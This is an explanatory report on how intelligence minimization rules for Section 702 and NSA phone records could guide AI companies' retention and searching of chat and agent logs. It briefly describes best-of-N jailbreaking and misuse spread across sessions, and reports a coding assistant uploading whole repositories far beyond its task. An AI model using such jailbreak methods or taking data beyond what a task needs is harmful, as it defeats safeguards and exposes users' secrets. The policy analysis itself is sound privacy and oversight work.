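# Lessons from intelligence minimization rules for retaining and searching AI usage logs

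## What minimization rules do, and what AI companies store

Minimization rules govern whether an organisation may collect information about people who are not the target of its inquiry, how long it may keep that information, and who may use or receive it. Intelligence agencies that hold intercepted emails and phone calls have long worked under such rules, and courts, inspectors and oversight boards have documented how well the agencies followed them. AI companies now hold similar records in usage logs, which store prompts, outputs and account data. These logs can reveal as much about a person as a mailbox does, and the companies have a reason to search them.

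That reason is misuse that can't be detected from any single request. An attacker who wants a model's help with a break-in can spread the work over many harmless-looking sessions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps 30 days of traffic to its strongest systems. Its policy, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, describes one form of this misuse, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. According to the policy, espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only when software can compare many requests. The company can compare requests only if it has kept them, and because it does not know in advance which customers are attackers, it must keep everyone's conversations for a time. The question is which rules would let it search for attackers without much harm to other customers.

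### One email, seven stages

Section 702, a 2008 US law, let agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without a separate court order for each target. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force continue until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Suppose the agencies suspect a machine-parts dealer abroad of supplying a weapons programme. An accountant in Ohio emails him about an unpaid invoice and mentions her husband's surgery.

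The first step is *collection*. The dealer is a lawful target because he is outside the United States and is not a US person (a citizen, a permanent resident, or a US company or association). *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a US government guide, says that three analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) review every proposed target before the government compels an email provider to hand over the messages. The provider hands over the accountant's email with the rest. This is incidental collection: the government gathers the communications of people it did not target because they were in contact with someone it did. Incidental collection is hard to avoid because a communication generally has at least two parties, as *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, another government explainer, points out.

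In *storage*, the email is kept in a database in "unminimized" form, meaning no one has yet judged its relevance or removed any names. Only analysts trained in the rules may see it there. The next stage is the *query*, a search of the stored data by a term such as a name, number or email address. The ordinary rules apply to a search for the dealer's address, but a search for the accountant's address is subject to extra limits on purpose, record-keeping and approval because she is a US person.

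Rules for *reading* apply next, when an analyst opens the message. They can restrict who may open it and add protection for particular material, such as correspondence between lawyers and clients. Once the analyst has read about the surgery, the rules cannot undo that, which is why the earlier stages matter so much.

At the *sharing* stage, which agencies call dissemination, the analyst writes a report on the dealer and masks the accountant's name, replacing it with a phrase such as "named U.S. person #1". Masking is based on a rule in the U.S. Code that bars agencies from identifying a US person without consent when they share information that is not foreign intelligence, unless the identity is necessary. Agencies sometimes give the masked name to a reader of the report, and they publish yearly counts of how often they do so. A separate restriction bars the FBI from using the accountant's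 email to prosecute her, unless the case concerns national security or one of a few very serious crimes.

A retention limit governs *deletion* by setting the date or condition after which the agency must delete stored data. For unminimized Section 702 material, the limit applies regardless of the nationality of the people in it. To comply fully, an agency must purge the data, meaning delete it from every system that holds a copy, so it has to know where the copies are. *Audit* comes last. The Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence review each agency with access to the unminimized material at least every two months, and the Justice Department checks every targeting decision and every query about a US person.

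The U.S. Code (2023) required the Attorney General to adopt minimization procedures for Section 702 that fit a definition found elsewhere in the surveillance law. That definition, which the U.S. Code also applies to physical searches, calls for specific procedures reasonably designed to minimize the acquisition and retention of non-public information about US persons who have not consented, and to prohibit its dissemination, in a way "consistent with the need of the United States" for foreign intelligence. The last condition creates a balancing test, in which an agency that can show a broader need may keep more. The definition also covers only US persons, so the dealer's innocent cousin who writes to him from Ankara gets much less protection than the accountant. An AI company with customers in many countries could borrow the stages, but it would have trouble defending different protections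 for different nationalities.

### One conversation and one agent run

A woman might ask a chatbot to explain her father's blood test, upload the laboratory report, and wonder whether he should tell his employer. The log would then hold health details about a man who never opened an account. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large US developers and concluded that companies may collect health and biometric data from chats, along with uploaded files. The paper also argued that a conversation draws out more context about a person than a form or a search box does.

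The father is in the accountant's position, but for a different reason. The company wasn't targeting anyone when it stored the conversation; it routinely stores conversations, partly so that users can return to them. Agencies filter at collection by choosing whom to target. A company's main choices at that stage are how much data its product uploads and whether it offers zero data retention, which means not storing a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request. For everyone not covered by that arrangement, protection has to come after collection.

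At the query stage, software usually searches first, with classifiers scanning the traffic and attaching an automated flag to conversations, or patterns of conversations, that may be misuse. Access rules then limit which staff may read what. For the models it hosts on its Azure cloud, Microsoft lets reviewers see only data that its monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. Reviewers retrieve the data using the identifier of a single request, after a manager approves access. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts when sharing them with outside contractors, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). This resembles a weak form of masking, because a name in the text of a chat can remain after the account label is removed. For audit, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps an access log of who viewed stored data.

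An agent transcript contains far more. An AI agent carries out a task through tools such as a browser or a command line, and its transcript records the instructions, tool calls, results and outputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a system that takes screenshots of its browser window and can use a user's email and documents. The screenshots stop while the user takes control to type a password. Coding agents handle source code and, often, credentials. Anthropic's *Data usage* covers sessions that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, agree to share. Software removes known patterns of API keys (strings that work like passwords between programs), but source code and file contents are uploaded unchanged, along with the transcripts of any helper agents. The software could miss a secret in an unfamiliar format. The log of a single afternoon's debugging may therefore contain an employer's code,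 its customers' records and a colleague's emails.

A failure at the collection stage is hard to repair later. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that Grok Build, a coding assistant from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, was uploading entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as it needed. Musk promised to delete everything, but developers whose repositories contained passwords might still have to replace them because the passwords had already been exposed.

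### How long the companies keep it

The table gives the default periods that companies publish and often revise. The main sources for consumer products are Google's notice, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and a Microsoft privacy FAQ. The business terms come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and its help article on Enterprise plans, the *FAQ* from SpaceXSI (the name Grok's maker was using by October 2026), and developer documentation from OpenAI and Google. "API" means the connection through which a customer's own software sends prompts to a model.

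| Company | Product | Default period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro, Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years for flagged chats |
| Google | Gemini Apps | 18 months | 72 hours for temporary chats or with activity saving off; up to 3 years after human review |
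| Microsoft | Copilot (before the August 2026 app) | 18 months | Users can delete sooner |
| OpenAI | API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | No customer content in those logs under zero data retention, with narrow exceptions |
| Anthropic | API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged content |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | Indefinite | The customer can set a shorter period |
| Google | Google Cloud, most Google models | No routine abuse log | Up to 90 days for prompts under investigation |
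| SpaceXSI | Grok API | 30 days | No storage under zero data retention |

AI companies' retention policies often mention thirty days, which is a little misleading. ChatGPT and the consumer versions of Claude start counting the thirty days only when the user deletes a chat, so they keep undeleted chats indefinitely. In Gemini and Copilot, the retention period starts automatically.

Flags and human review override the default retention periods, and both can affect innocent people. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for two years, about 24 times the ordinary API period, and the classifier's scores for seven years. A mistaken flag therefore prolongs the exposure of people the retention limit should protect. Once a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it from the account.

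Anthropic's statements about API data retention do not quite agree. Its help page, as of June 2026, said the company deleted inputs and outputs within 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of November, says the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A customer who read both could not be sure which rule applied to an ordinary request.

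Agent transcripts, which include some of the most revealing records, tend to be kept longer than chats. OpenAI allows itself 90 days to purge a deleted agent run, compared with 30 for an ordinary chat. For agents that it hosts, Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, when an organisation can access them through Anthropic's compliance tool, are kept for six years by default.

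### State power and contract

Lessons from intelligence agencies need adjusting before they apply to an AI company. The US government can compel a provider to hand over messages without the consent of the people who wrote them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which approves the surveillance procedures, can hold a provider in contempt for disobeying its order. An AI customer has at least accepted terms, although King and colleagues describe that consent as thin, because consumers rarely read privacy policies and, in May 2025, all six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default.

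FISC orders are classified. Lawmakers said the court had approved another year of Section 702 surveillance in March 2026, and by late June the order was apparently still unpublished, despite a request from the two senior members of the Senate intelligence committee. AI companies publish their terms, but terms are only promises about what a company will do. It took an outside researcher to find out what Grok Build was uploading.

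Customers can also leave or negotiate, though larger customers have more bargaining power, and the father with the blood test has no contract to cancel. OpenAI grants zero data retention only to customers it approves. SpaceXSI lets many administrators turn it on themselves but advises most of them not to. By default, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from its standard prompt logging, but not customers on its online terms.

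Closing the account is the worst a company can do to a user on its own authority. The responses listed in Google's cloud terms range from a request for clarification to suspension or termination. An agency's report can lead to an arrest. That difference supports somewhat looser rules for companies' searches, but only while the data stays inside the company and serves the purpose for which the company kept it.

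Mission creep is the use of data for purposes beyond the one that justified keeping it. Agencies face it when other investigators learn that a useful database exists. Companies also face it for commercial reasons. Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* reported that Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could use people's conversations with its AI products to target advertising. A company can often add a new purpose by rewriting its own terms, while an agency usually needs a change in the law.

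### What oversight reports can show

Much of the public evidence on minimization comes from compliance reports, which count only the breaches that someone detected and reported. Under the Section 702 rules, agencies must report every improper query to Congress and the FISC, even one caused by a typo. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* reports only a small number of CIA incidents since 2008, which may mean that officers were careful or that reviewers missed most of the breaches. A rising count is just as hard to interpret, because better auditing raises it even when conduct stays the same. Even a review of every recorded query misses searches that a system failed to record, so the number of reported breaches is best treated as a minimum.

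The amount of incidental collection is even less certain. The agencies have not managed to produce a reliable estimate of how often they collect US persons' communications, and they say they want a method that would not itself unduly violate those people's privacy. An AI company would have the same difficulty counting the third parties in its logs, because a person or program would have to read the logs to find them.

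Access logs have a similar weakness. They show improper reading only if they cover every route to the data and somebody examines the entries. When Axios reported on Grok Build, it was still unclear how many customers the uploads had affected, how long the company had stored the data, and whether anyone had opened it.

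## NSA phone records and internet data: rules the computers did not enforce

In May 2006 the FISC began letting the NSA collect the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies, on condition that analysts search them only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. For more than two and a half years, the agency's software violated that condition every day, apparently without anyone intending it. The court's orders and the analysts' training included the rule, but nobody had built it fully into the computers that handled the records.

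### The rules for phone records

President George W. Bush secretly authorised the programme in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. In 2006 the government moved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records, and the FISC then renewed its approval about every ninety days. The public learned of it in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

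The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent US agency that reviews counterterrorism surveillance. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains that the companies sent new records every day, listing each call's phone numbers, date, time and length. The records did not include what anyone said or who owned the phones, although the government could find an owner through a reverse directory or a subpoena. Most were for calls between two people inside the United States.

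A search began with a "seed", usually a phone number. Before an analyst could use it, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organisation listed in the court's orders. "Articulable" meant that the official had to point to facts, not just a hunch. In an example from PCLOB, one intelligence report indicates that a man has emailed a known suspect to further terrorist activity, another supplies a phone number he probably uses, and together they justify a search on that number. Approval lasted a year, or six months if the number appeared to belong to a US person. Officials could not approve an American's number solely because of speech, worship or other activity that the First Amendment protects, but they could count attendance at a rally or a place of worship alongside other evidence.

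The suspicion applied only to the seed number. From there an analyst could move outwards through three "hops": the numbers in contact with the seed, the numbers in contact with those, and the numbers in contact with those again. PCLOB calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, the first hop would reach 75 numbers, the second 5,625, and a single three-hop search would return records involving more than 420,000 phone numbers. The real figure was presumably lower because people share contacts, but only a great deal of overlap would make it small.

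The NSA had to delete each record within five years of receiving it, but this limit did not apply to records that had turned up in a search. Analysts could share search results with trained colleagues and search within them for terms that no official had approved. This exception grew much larger in 2012, when the FISC let the NSA run every approved seed automatically, out to three hops, and copy the results into a repository called the corporate store. The agency used fewer than 300 seeds that year. On PCLOB's assumptions, a store built from about 300 seeds would hold records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, with no suspicion threshold. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches, though other NSA rules may have.

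The threshold therefore protected the original database much better than the people whose records were in it. An AI company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. An investigator who starts from one flagged account might pull the conversations of every account that shares its payment card or network address. If the rules on access and deletion cover the usage log but not the investigator's case file, the innocent customers in that file lose their protection because someone else was flagged.

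### The alert list

Before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) began supervising the programme, the NSA had built an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. The system compared incoming call records with the list and notified analysts of any match. After May 2006 the agency adjusted it so that only approved numbers led to further analysis of the phone records, but the system still compared incoming records with the whole list. In mid-January 2009, according to the FISC's *Order* (2009), the list held 17,835 identifiers (phone numbers and similar codes), of which only 1,935 (about 11%) had met the suspicion threshold.

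A match on an unapproved number did limited damage by itself, because the software only alerted an analyst that the number might deserve a closer look and did not trace its contacts. When the NSA later reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the programme, it found that the alert list had prompted 31 of them and that none came from a search on an unapproved number. Still, the system was checking the calls of people with no connection to any investigation against thousands of numbers that had not passed the test, and the court had allowed the collection only because the test was supposed to prevent that.

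The court had restricted access to "archived data". The government said some NSA staff took this to mean records already filed in certain databases, so they thought they could search incoming records freely. The NSA said it was unsurprising that its lawyers had approved the procedure, since it resembled the practice for other kinds of intercepts. Judge Reggie Walton, who had most recently renewed the programme, wrote that the interpretation "strains credulity". Under that interpretation, the NSA could have avoided the restriction by choosing where to store the data.

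AI companies face a similar ambiguity, because their classifiers can scan conversations both as they arrive and after they are stored. A rule about "searching logs" may not specify whether scanning a live conversation counts as a search. Someone with authority should decide this in writing, because otherwise an engineer will decide it unintentionally.

The court took so long to catch the problem because the NSA repeatedly misdescribed the list. In August 2006 the agency reported that the list held 3,980 numbers, that every foreign number on it had met the threshold, and that every domestic number had either the court's approval or direct contact with a qualifying foreign number. The agency included versions of this description in every later report until December 2008. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but the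 people familiar with the programme did not correct it. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, later told the court that key staff had never fully understood what the others meant by the terms in the report, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

Those two admissions explain more than the dispute over the word "archived" does. The lawyers made promises about software they did not understand, and apparently nobody who understood it checked the promises against the code.

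Justice Department lawyers, rather than NSA staff, noticed the violation. The government's *Memorandum of US* (2009) records that the alert list came up at a briefing they attended at the NSA on 9 January 2009. The court received a preliminary notice of the violation within a week. A wider review of the NSA's systems then found a second automated tool that had been querying the phone records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. In June the government reported another breach, in which the NSA had loaded search results, with Americans' information still in them, into a database that other agencies could open.

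Analysts' own searches had also broken the rules. The FISC had let the NSA raise the number of analysts with access to 85, and the agency had trained the new ones in the rules. Yet over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realizing it, using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the threshold. The NSA suspended their access until they had more training, and changed the search tool so that analysts had to turn on access to the phone records and acknowledge doing so. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched for five more unapproved identifiers. Between December and January, two analysts used another 280, apparently with the new version in place.

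More training would have done little to fix this, because a person who does not know she is using the restricted database will not know to apply its rules, however well she has learned them.

### What Judge Walton ordered

On 2 March 2009 Walton wrote that the NSA had violated the minimization procedures so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue because the government insisted that it was vital to national security, but he barred analysts from searching the database without the court's permission for each number. The NSA could search without permission only to meet an imminent threat to human life, and then had to notify the court in writing by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Technical staff could still enter the database to check the data and to build and test safeguards.

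The government also had to finish its review of the whole system, justify the programme's value in sworn statements, and swear that it had tested its technical fixes and shown that they worked. Walton made the last demand because the modified search tool had not stopped the analysts and, in a separate case, the NSA had discovered in January that a filter against over-collection had not worked since the site using it went live the previous July. He wrote that he could not accept "the mere introduction of technological remedies" as proof that a problem was solved.

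These restrictions lasted six months, until September 2009, when Walton let NSA officials approve seeds again under more detailed rules. By the time PCLOB examined the programme, the software blocked searches on unapproved numbers and any attempt to go beyond the third hop. Between late 2009 and late 2013 the government reported ten types of violation to the court. Only one was a search on a term without current approval, by an analyst who used a term whose approval had expired earlier that month. Before the block, 31 analysts had run more than two thousand such searches in five days. Even allowing for undetected breaches, the block seems the only likely explanation for so large a difference.

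No comparable technical control enforced the five-year retention limit. Technical staff came across nearly 3,000 files of call records past the limit on a server, among files the NSA had used while moving records to a new system. Because they destroyed the files promptly, the agency could not estimate how many records it had kept too long. The lapse was fairly harmless because intelligence analysts had no access to the server, but the NSA had not known the files were there.

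### What the records were worth

Walton asked whether the programme justified its intrusion at all, a question that compliance reviews tend to skip. The government told him that its 275 reports had identified 2,549 phone identifiers associated with its targets, and cited three preliminary investigations that the FBI had opened based on tips. He replied that opening a preliminary investigation "does not seem particularly significant" by itself.

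PCLOB reviewed the question again in 2014, with access to classified briefings and documents, and concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect in seven years, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might well have found him anyway.

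The records did supply extra leads about people already under suspicion, though these mostly duplicated what the FBI gathered by other means. They could also show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved investigators from chasing false leads. PCLOB accepted that this mattered when time was short, but doubted that it justified routinely collecting a whole country's phone records. It also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the board's recommendation to end it.

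The intelligence agencies had checked the facts in the draft chapter on effectiveness, so an overlooked success is unlikely. The programme found almost nothing, which weakens the government's side of the balancing test in minimization law. Keeping five years of records and following contacts out to three hops might have seemed tolerable if the programme had found plots, but without such results even perfect compliance would not have done much to justify it.

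### Leaving the records with the phone companies

Congress ended the bulk programme with the USA Freedom Act of 2015, and the daily deliveries stopped that November. The phone companies kept the records they needed for their own business, and the NSA had to request the records it wanted. Federal rules already required the companies to keep toll billing records for eighteen months.

The government first asked the FISC to approve a specific term, such as a phone number, by showing reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to international terrorism. A judge now applied this threshold, which NSA officials had once applied themselves. The NSA sent the approved term to the companies, which returned the records of calls to and from it. The agency extracted the contacts' numbers and sent them to the companies, which returned the records of those contacts' calls. Collection stopped after this second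 hop. An order could run for 180 days, and the companies kept supplying new records while it lasted.

If each number has 75 new contacts, as PCLOB assumed, dropping the third hop cuts the reach of a search from more than 420,000 numbers to 5,625. Even so, the government's statistics for 2017 show about 534 million call records, including duplicates, for 40 targets, or more than 13 million per target.

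In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had obtained under the new law since 2015, because it could not separate the records it had no legal right to from the rest. Analysts had noticed irregularities some months earlier. The New York Times reported that one or more companies had answered requests with a mixture of correct records and numbers the target had never been in contact with. The NSA had then sent those wrong numbers back to the companies as if they were first-hop contacts, and received the records of people with no connection to the target.

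There had been a warning of this in the bulk programme. Without notice, one phone company had changed software in a system that the NSA did not run, and the change sent the agency a large quantity of customers' credit card numbers. Six months later, after repeated attempts at a fix, a significant number were still arriving.

The NSA said in 2018 that it had dealt with the cause of the bad records, but documents the American Civil Liberties Union later obtained showed another error that October. The agency shut the programme down in early 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020. According to a February 2020 PCLOB report, the programme cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information that the FBI did not already have. One led the FBI to vet a person, but it took no further action. The other led it to open a foreign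 intelligence investigation.

The bulk programme had also yielded very little, even though the NSA held all the records itself, so the poor yield should not be blamed on leaving the records with the companies. The redesign partly achieved its privacy aim, since most Americans' call records left the government's database and a judge had to approve each seed. Its weakness was that it split each search among several organisations, none of which could check the whole chain, so bad data from one company led the NSA to make unlawful requests. An AI company that left its logs with its business customers would depend on them in some of the same ways.

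### Internet traffic and a ban that relied on memory

The NSA collected Section 702 data from the internet's backbone as well as from email providers. In this "upstream" collection, the telecommunications companies that ran the backbone helped the NSA acquire communications in transit. The NSA gathered messages to and from its targets, and also messages between other people that contained a target's email address or similar identifier, a practice known as "about" collection. If the accountant in Ohio had emailed the dealer's address to a friend in Lyon, the NSA could have acquired that email even though the dealer never saw it.

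The equipment also captured messages in bundles. When a person opens a webmail inbox, a screenful of emails may load in one transmission, and if even one mentioned a target, the NSA received them all. The government explained this to the FISC only in May 2011, about three years after the court first approved the collection. The NSA then reviewed a sample of roughly 50,000 transmissions by hand. Judge John Bates used the results to estimate, in an opinion of 3 October 2011, that the agency might be acquiring as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year under a programme legally based on targeting foreigners abroad.

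Bates found that the minimization procedures for these bundles satisfied neither the statute nor the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He also noted that the government had now admitted to a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme for the third time in less than three years. One of the earlier admissions concerned the phone-records programme.

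The NSA responded with new procedures, which Bates approved that November. It would segregate the bundles most likely to contain domestic messages and cut the retention limit for upstream data from five years to two. Analysts could no longer search upstream data using the identifiers of US persons. That ban provided much of the protection. The accountant's emails might still be in someone else's bundle, but analysts were not supposed to find them by searching for her address.

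NSA analysts ran prohibited searches far more often than the court knew. The government disclosed the scale of the problem on 24 October 2016, nearly three weeks after a hearing on the yearly renewal at which it could have done so. The court complained of a "lack of candor" and called the matter a very serious Fourth Amendment issue. According to Judge Rosemary Collyer's opinion of April 2017, the NSA estimated that about 85% of the queries for a certain group of people, made in one search tool over six months, had broken the rules. These were not random searches of the public, since the people were Americans abroad who were already under surveillance by separate court order. Still, the violation rate was surprisingly high for a prohibition that had been in force for four years.

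The government said human error was the main cause. The systems made that error easy because some tools searched several databases at once and included the upstream data unless the analyst remembered to opt out. Collyer thought that making analysts opt in would have been better for compliance, and the FBI later made that change to its own search screens. With an opt-out, an analyst has to remember the ban at every search, and a single lapse violates it. If she forgets to opt in, she only misses a result and can run the search again.

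In March 2017 the government proposed to end "about" collection, the practice that had made upstream data so risky, and Collyer approved the revised procedures on 26 April. The NSA committed to destroying most of the upstream data it had gathered under the old rules. The agency said its equipment could not exclude every "about" message without also losing some messages to or from a target. In exchange, the court relaxed the ban and let analysts search newly collected upstream data for US persons, on the same terms as other Section 702 data. Congress prohibited "about" collection in 2024. It had not resumed by April 2026, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff-written *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

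That trade seems reasonable. The ban had depended on thousands of separate searches being done correctly, while ending "about" collection kept a whole class of strangers' messages out of the database. AI companies face the same choice when they decide how much a coding agent uploads.

### Staff who looked up people they knew

Nearly all of these violations were accidents, and PCLOB saw no evidence of bad faith by anyone in the phone-records programme. But in September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that investigators had substantiated 12 cases since the start of 2003 of staff intentionally misusing surveillance systems elsewhere in the agency. Most cases involved the staff's partners, former partners or other people they knew.

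The cases came to light in different ways. In 2005, on his first day with access to the system, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend. An audit caught him four days later, and he said he had wanted to practise. Another employee, posted abroad, listened to the calls of foreign women from 1998 to 2003. He was caught only because one of them, a US government employee he was having an affair with, suspected that he was monitoring her phone and told a colleague. Several others confessed, some during the polygraph tests that the NSA gives to people with security clearances.

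Twelve cases in a decade is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but the count is a minimum because it includes only detected breaches. Enough of the cases involved confessions to suggest that audits alone would have missed many of them. AI companies do not usually polygraph the people who review conversations, so they would have to rely more on access logs, and the 2005 case is a reason to check those logs within days of a search.

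## FBI searches of Section 702 data: written reasons, prior approval and audits

The FBI receives only a small part of what the agencies collect under Section 702, but its searches have caused the most controversy because it also investigates crime inside the United States. An FBI agent who reads the Ohio accountant's email can open an investigation of her, not just write a report about it as an NSA analyst could. In 2025 the FBI could search unminimized data from about 3% of targets, according to the April 2026 PCLOB staff report. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, cites the government's estimate of 349,823 targets that year, so the FBI's share was roughly 10,600.

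Between 2018 and 2024, the FBI, the FISC and Congress added written reasons, prior approval, training, discipline and audits for FBI searches of Section 702 data. Recorded searches for Americans fell by more than 90%, and nearly all the remaining searches followed the rules. The Justice Department later found that for ten years agents had also been able to pick out individuals' messages with a tool that kept no records.

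### Purpose, justification and design

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out a three-part standard for anyone who searches unminimized Section 702 data for intelligence. The searcher must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence, have "a specific factual basis" for believing that the search is reasonably likely to retrieve it, and design the search so that it does not retrieve other information unnecessarily.

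Suppose customs records show that the accountant paid for a restricted machine part on the dealer's behalf. An agent who searches for her email address probably meets the standard. If he searches for her surname alone, the search doesn't meet the design requirement, because it will also return results about strangers who share the name. If he adds everyone else at her firm in case one of them knows something, he lacks the required justification. If he is her former husband and wants to know whom she writes to, his purpose is improper, whatever facts he can cite.

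The FBI applied the standard badly for years. In October 2018 the FISC refused to approve the FBI's procedures, as Benger, Chertoff and colleagues recount in *Summary* (2019). The FBI's records did not distinguish searches for Americans from searches for foreigners, and agents did not have to write down why they expected a search to find anything. The court thought they had probably examined Americans' private messages "on arbitrary grounds". It recommended that agents record their reasons before reading the results of a search for an American. The government objected to the paperwork and warned that checking each person's nationality would delay analysis and discourage staff from searching. An appeals court upheld the ruling on record-keeping and left the question of written reasons open.

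The FBI continued to break the search rules. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a Brennan Center briefing, lists baseless searches for protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The Center is an advocacy group that wants judges to approve FBI searches of Section 702 data. Critics most often quote a total of about 278,000 improper searches, which became public in 2023 when the government released an earlier FISC opinion.

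Totals like that are hard to interpret because a "batch job" runs many searches at once under a single written reason. An analyst might use one to check fifty phone numbers from a terrorist's captured phone. Each number must meet the standard by itself, and if two of them fail, auditors count all fifty searches as improper. Between 2019 and 2021, the Justice Department identified tens of thousands of improper searches that came from batches. A large total can therefore reflect a handful of bad decisions, although each one may affect many people. An AI company would face the same problem if an investigator pasted five hundred account names into a log search with one sentence of explanation.

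### The reforms of 2021 to 2024

FBI agents often search several databases from one screen. Until the summer of 2021, that screen included Section 702 data unless agents opted out, much as the NSA's tools had done with upstream data, and many agents searched it without meaning to. That summer the FBI changed the default so that agents had to opt in. In June 2021 it had also begun to require a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more search terms.

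Agents first had to give written reasons the same year, but only before opening the messages a search had found. They could search for an American and study the metadata, such as who had written to whom, without giving any reason. By the time they had to write one, they knew what the search had found and could fit the reason to the result. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search, and the rule now covers metadata too. PCLOB's staff think this makes agents check their grounds for a search at the earliest stage. That seems right, although the staff could not separate the rule's effect from that of the other reforms.

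Searches for people in public life became subject to a separate rule in 2022, after several embarrassing incidents led the Justice Department to intervene. An agent now needs an FBI lawyer's approval to search for a religious organisation or a prominent member of one, and the Deputy Director's approval to search for a politician or a journalist. The FBI dropped a similar protection for academics after Congress left them out of the 2024 law.

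The FBI introduced disciplinary rules for improper searches in June 2023. If supervisors suspect that an agent searched recklessly or for personal reasons, they refer the case to the FBI's Inspection Division, and the agent immediately loses access to the data. Penalties for carelessness increase with the number of mistakes in the previous 24 months, from repeating the training, with individual instruction from a lawyer, to reassignment. Since July 2024, the person who approves an improper search can also face consequences. The FBI also made compliance part of the annual reviews of field office leaders, which affect their bonuses and promotion.

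In September 2023 the FBI extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to batches of searches of any size. Congress then wrote most of these measures into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024, which renewed Section 702 for two years. The Act also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for a US person in advance, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It barred the FBI from searching solely for evidence of a crime, except in such emergencies or to find evidence that prosecutors must preserve or hand over in court cases.

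Finally, the Act told the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for a US person within 180 days. Its lawyers had previously checked only a sample. They visited some field offices each year, usually looked at 90 days of searches, and reached some smaller offices only once in four years, so a careless agent there could have gone unnoticed for a long time. Now, in addition to the approver's check, an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each review every identified search, going through new ones weekly. They see the search term, the date, the analyst's name and the written reason.

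### What the counts show

The FBI's yearly counts cover December to November and include each search term only once, so an agent who searches for the same email address ten times adds one to the total. The "US person" is often a company, and the search term can also identify a piece of infrastructure.

| Year | US-person terms the FBI searched | Change | New rules during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
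| 2022 | 119,383 | – | Special approval for politicians, press and clergy |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Discipline; reason before the search; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | Approval and audit of every identified US-person search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | – |

An even larger fall came earlier, but it is weak evidence that changing the default reduced searches. The FBI searched for 3,171,012 US-person terms in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second half, after it had introduced the opt-in, a drop of 93%. According to a footnote in PCLOB's report, one user's large batches produced almost all of the first figure. That user was looking for possible American victims of a Russian attempt to break into critical infrastructure. By the second half of the year, those searches were no longer needed, and large batches also required a lawyer's approval. Without that user,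 the first-half total might have been no higher than the second-half total.

Searches for foreigners would have been a better test of the opt-in's effect, since it applied to them too. The FBI could not supply the numbers because it had shut down an important system and lost staff who might have reconstructed the data. The opt-in probably prevented many accidental searches, but the number is unknown.

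The 90% fall in 2024 is more impressive because no single user explains it. But it followed several reforms that came within a year of one another, so the counts cannot show which mattered most. The evidence is clearer for batch searches. Auditors have found only a few improper ones since September 2023, when lawyers began to approve them all, and most of those arose because the lawyer and agent misunderstood each other about what the search would cover. The old problem did not return even when batch searches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025.

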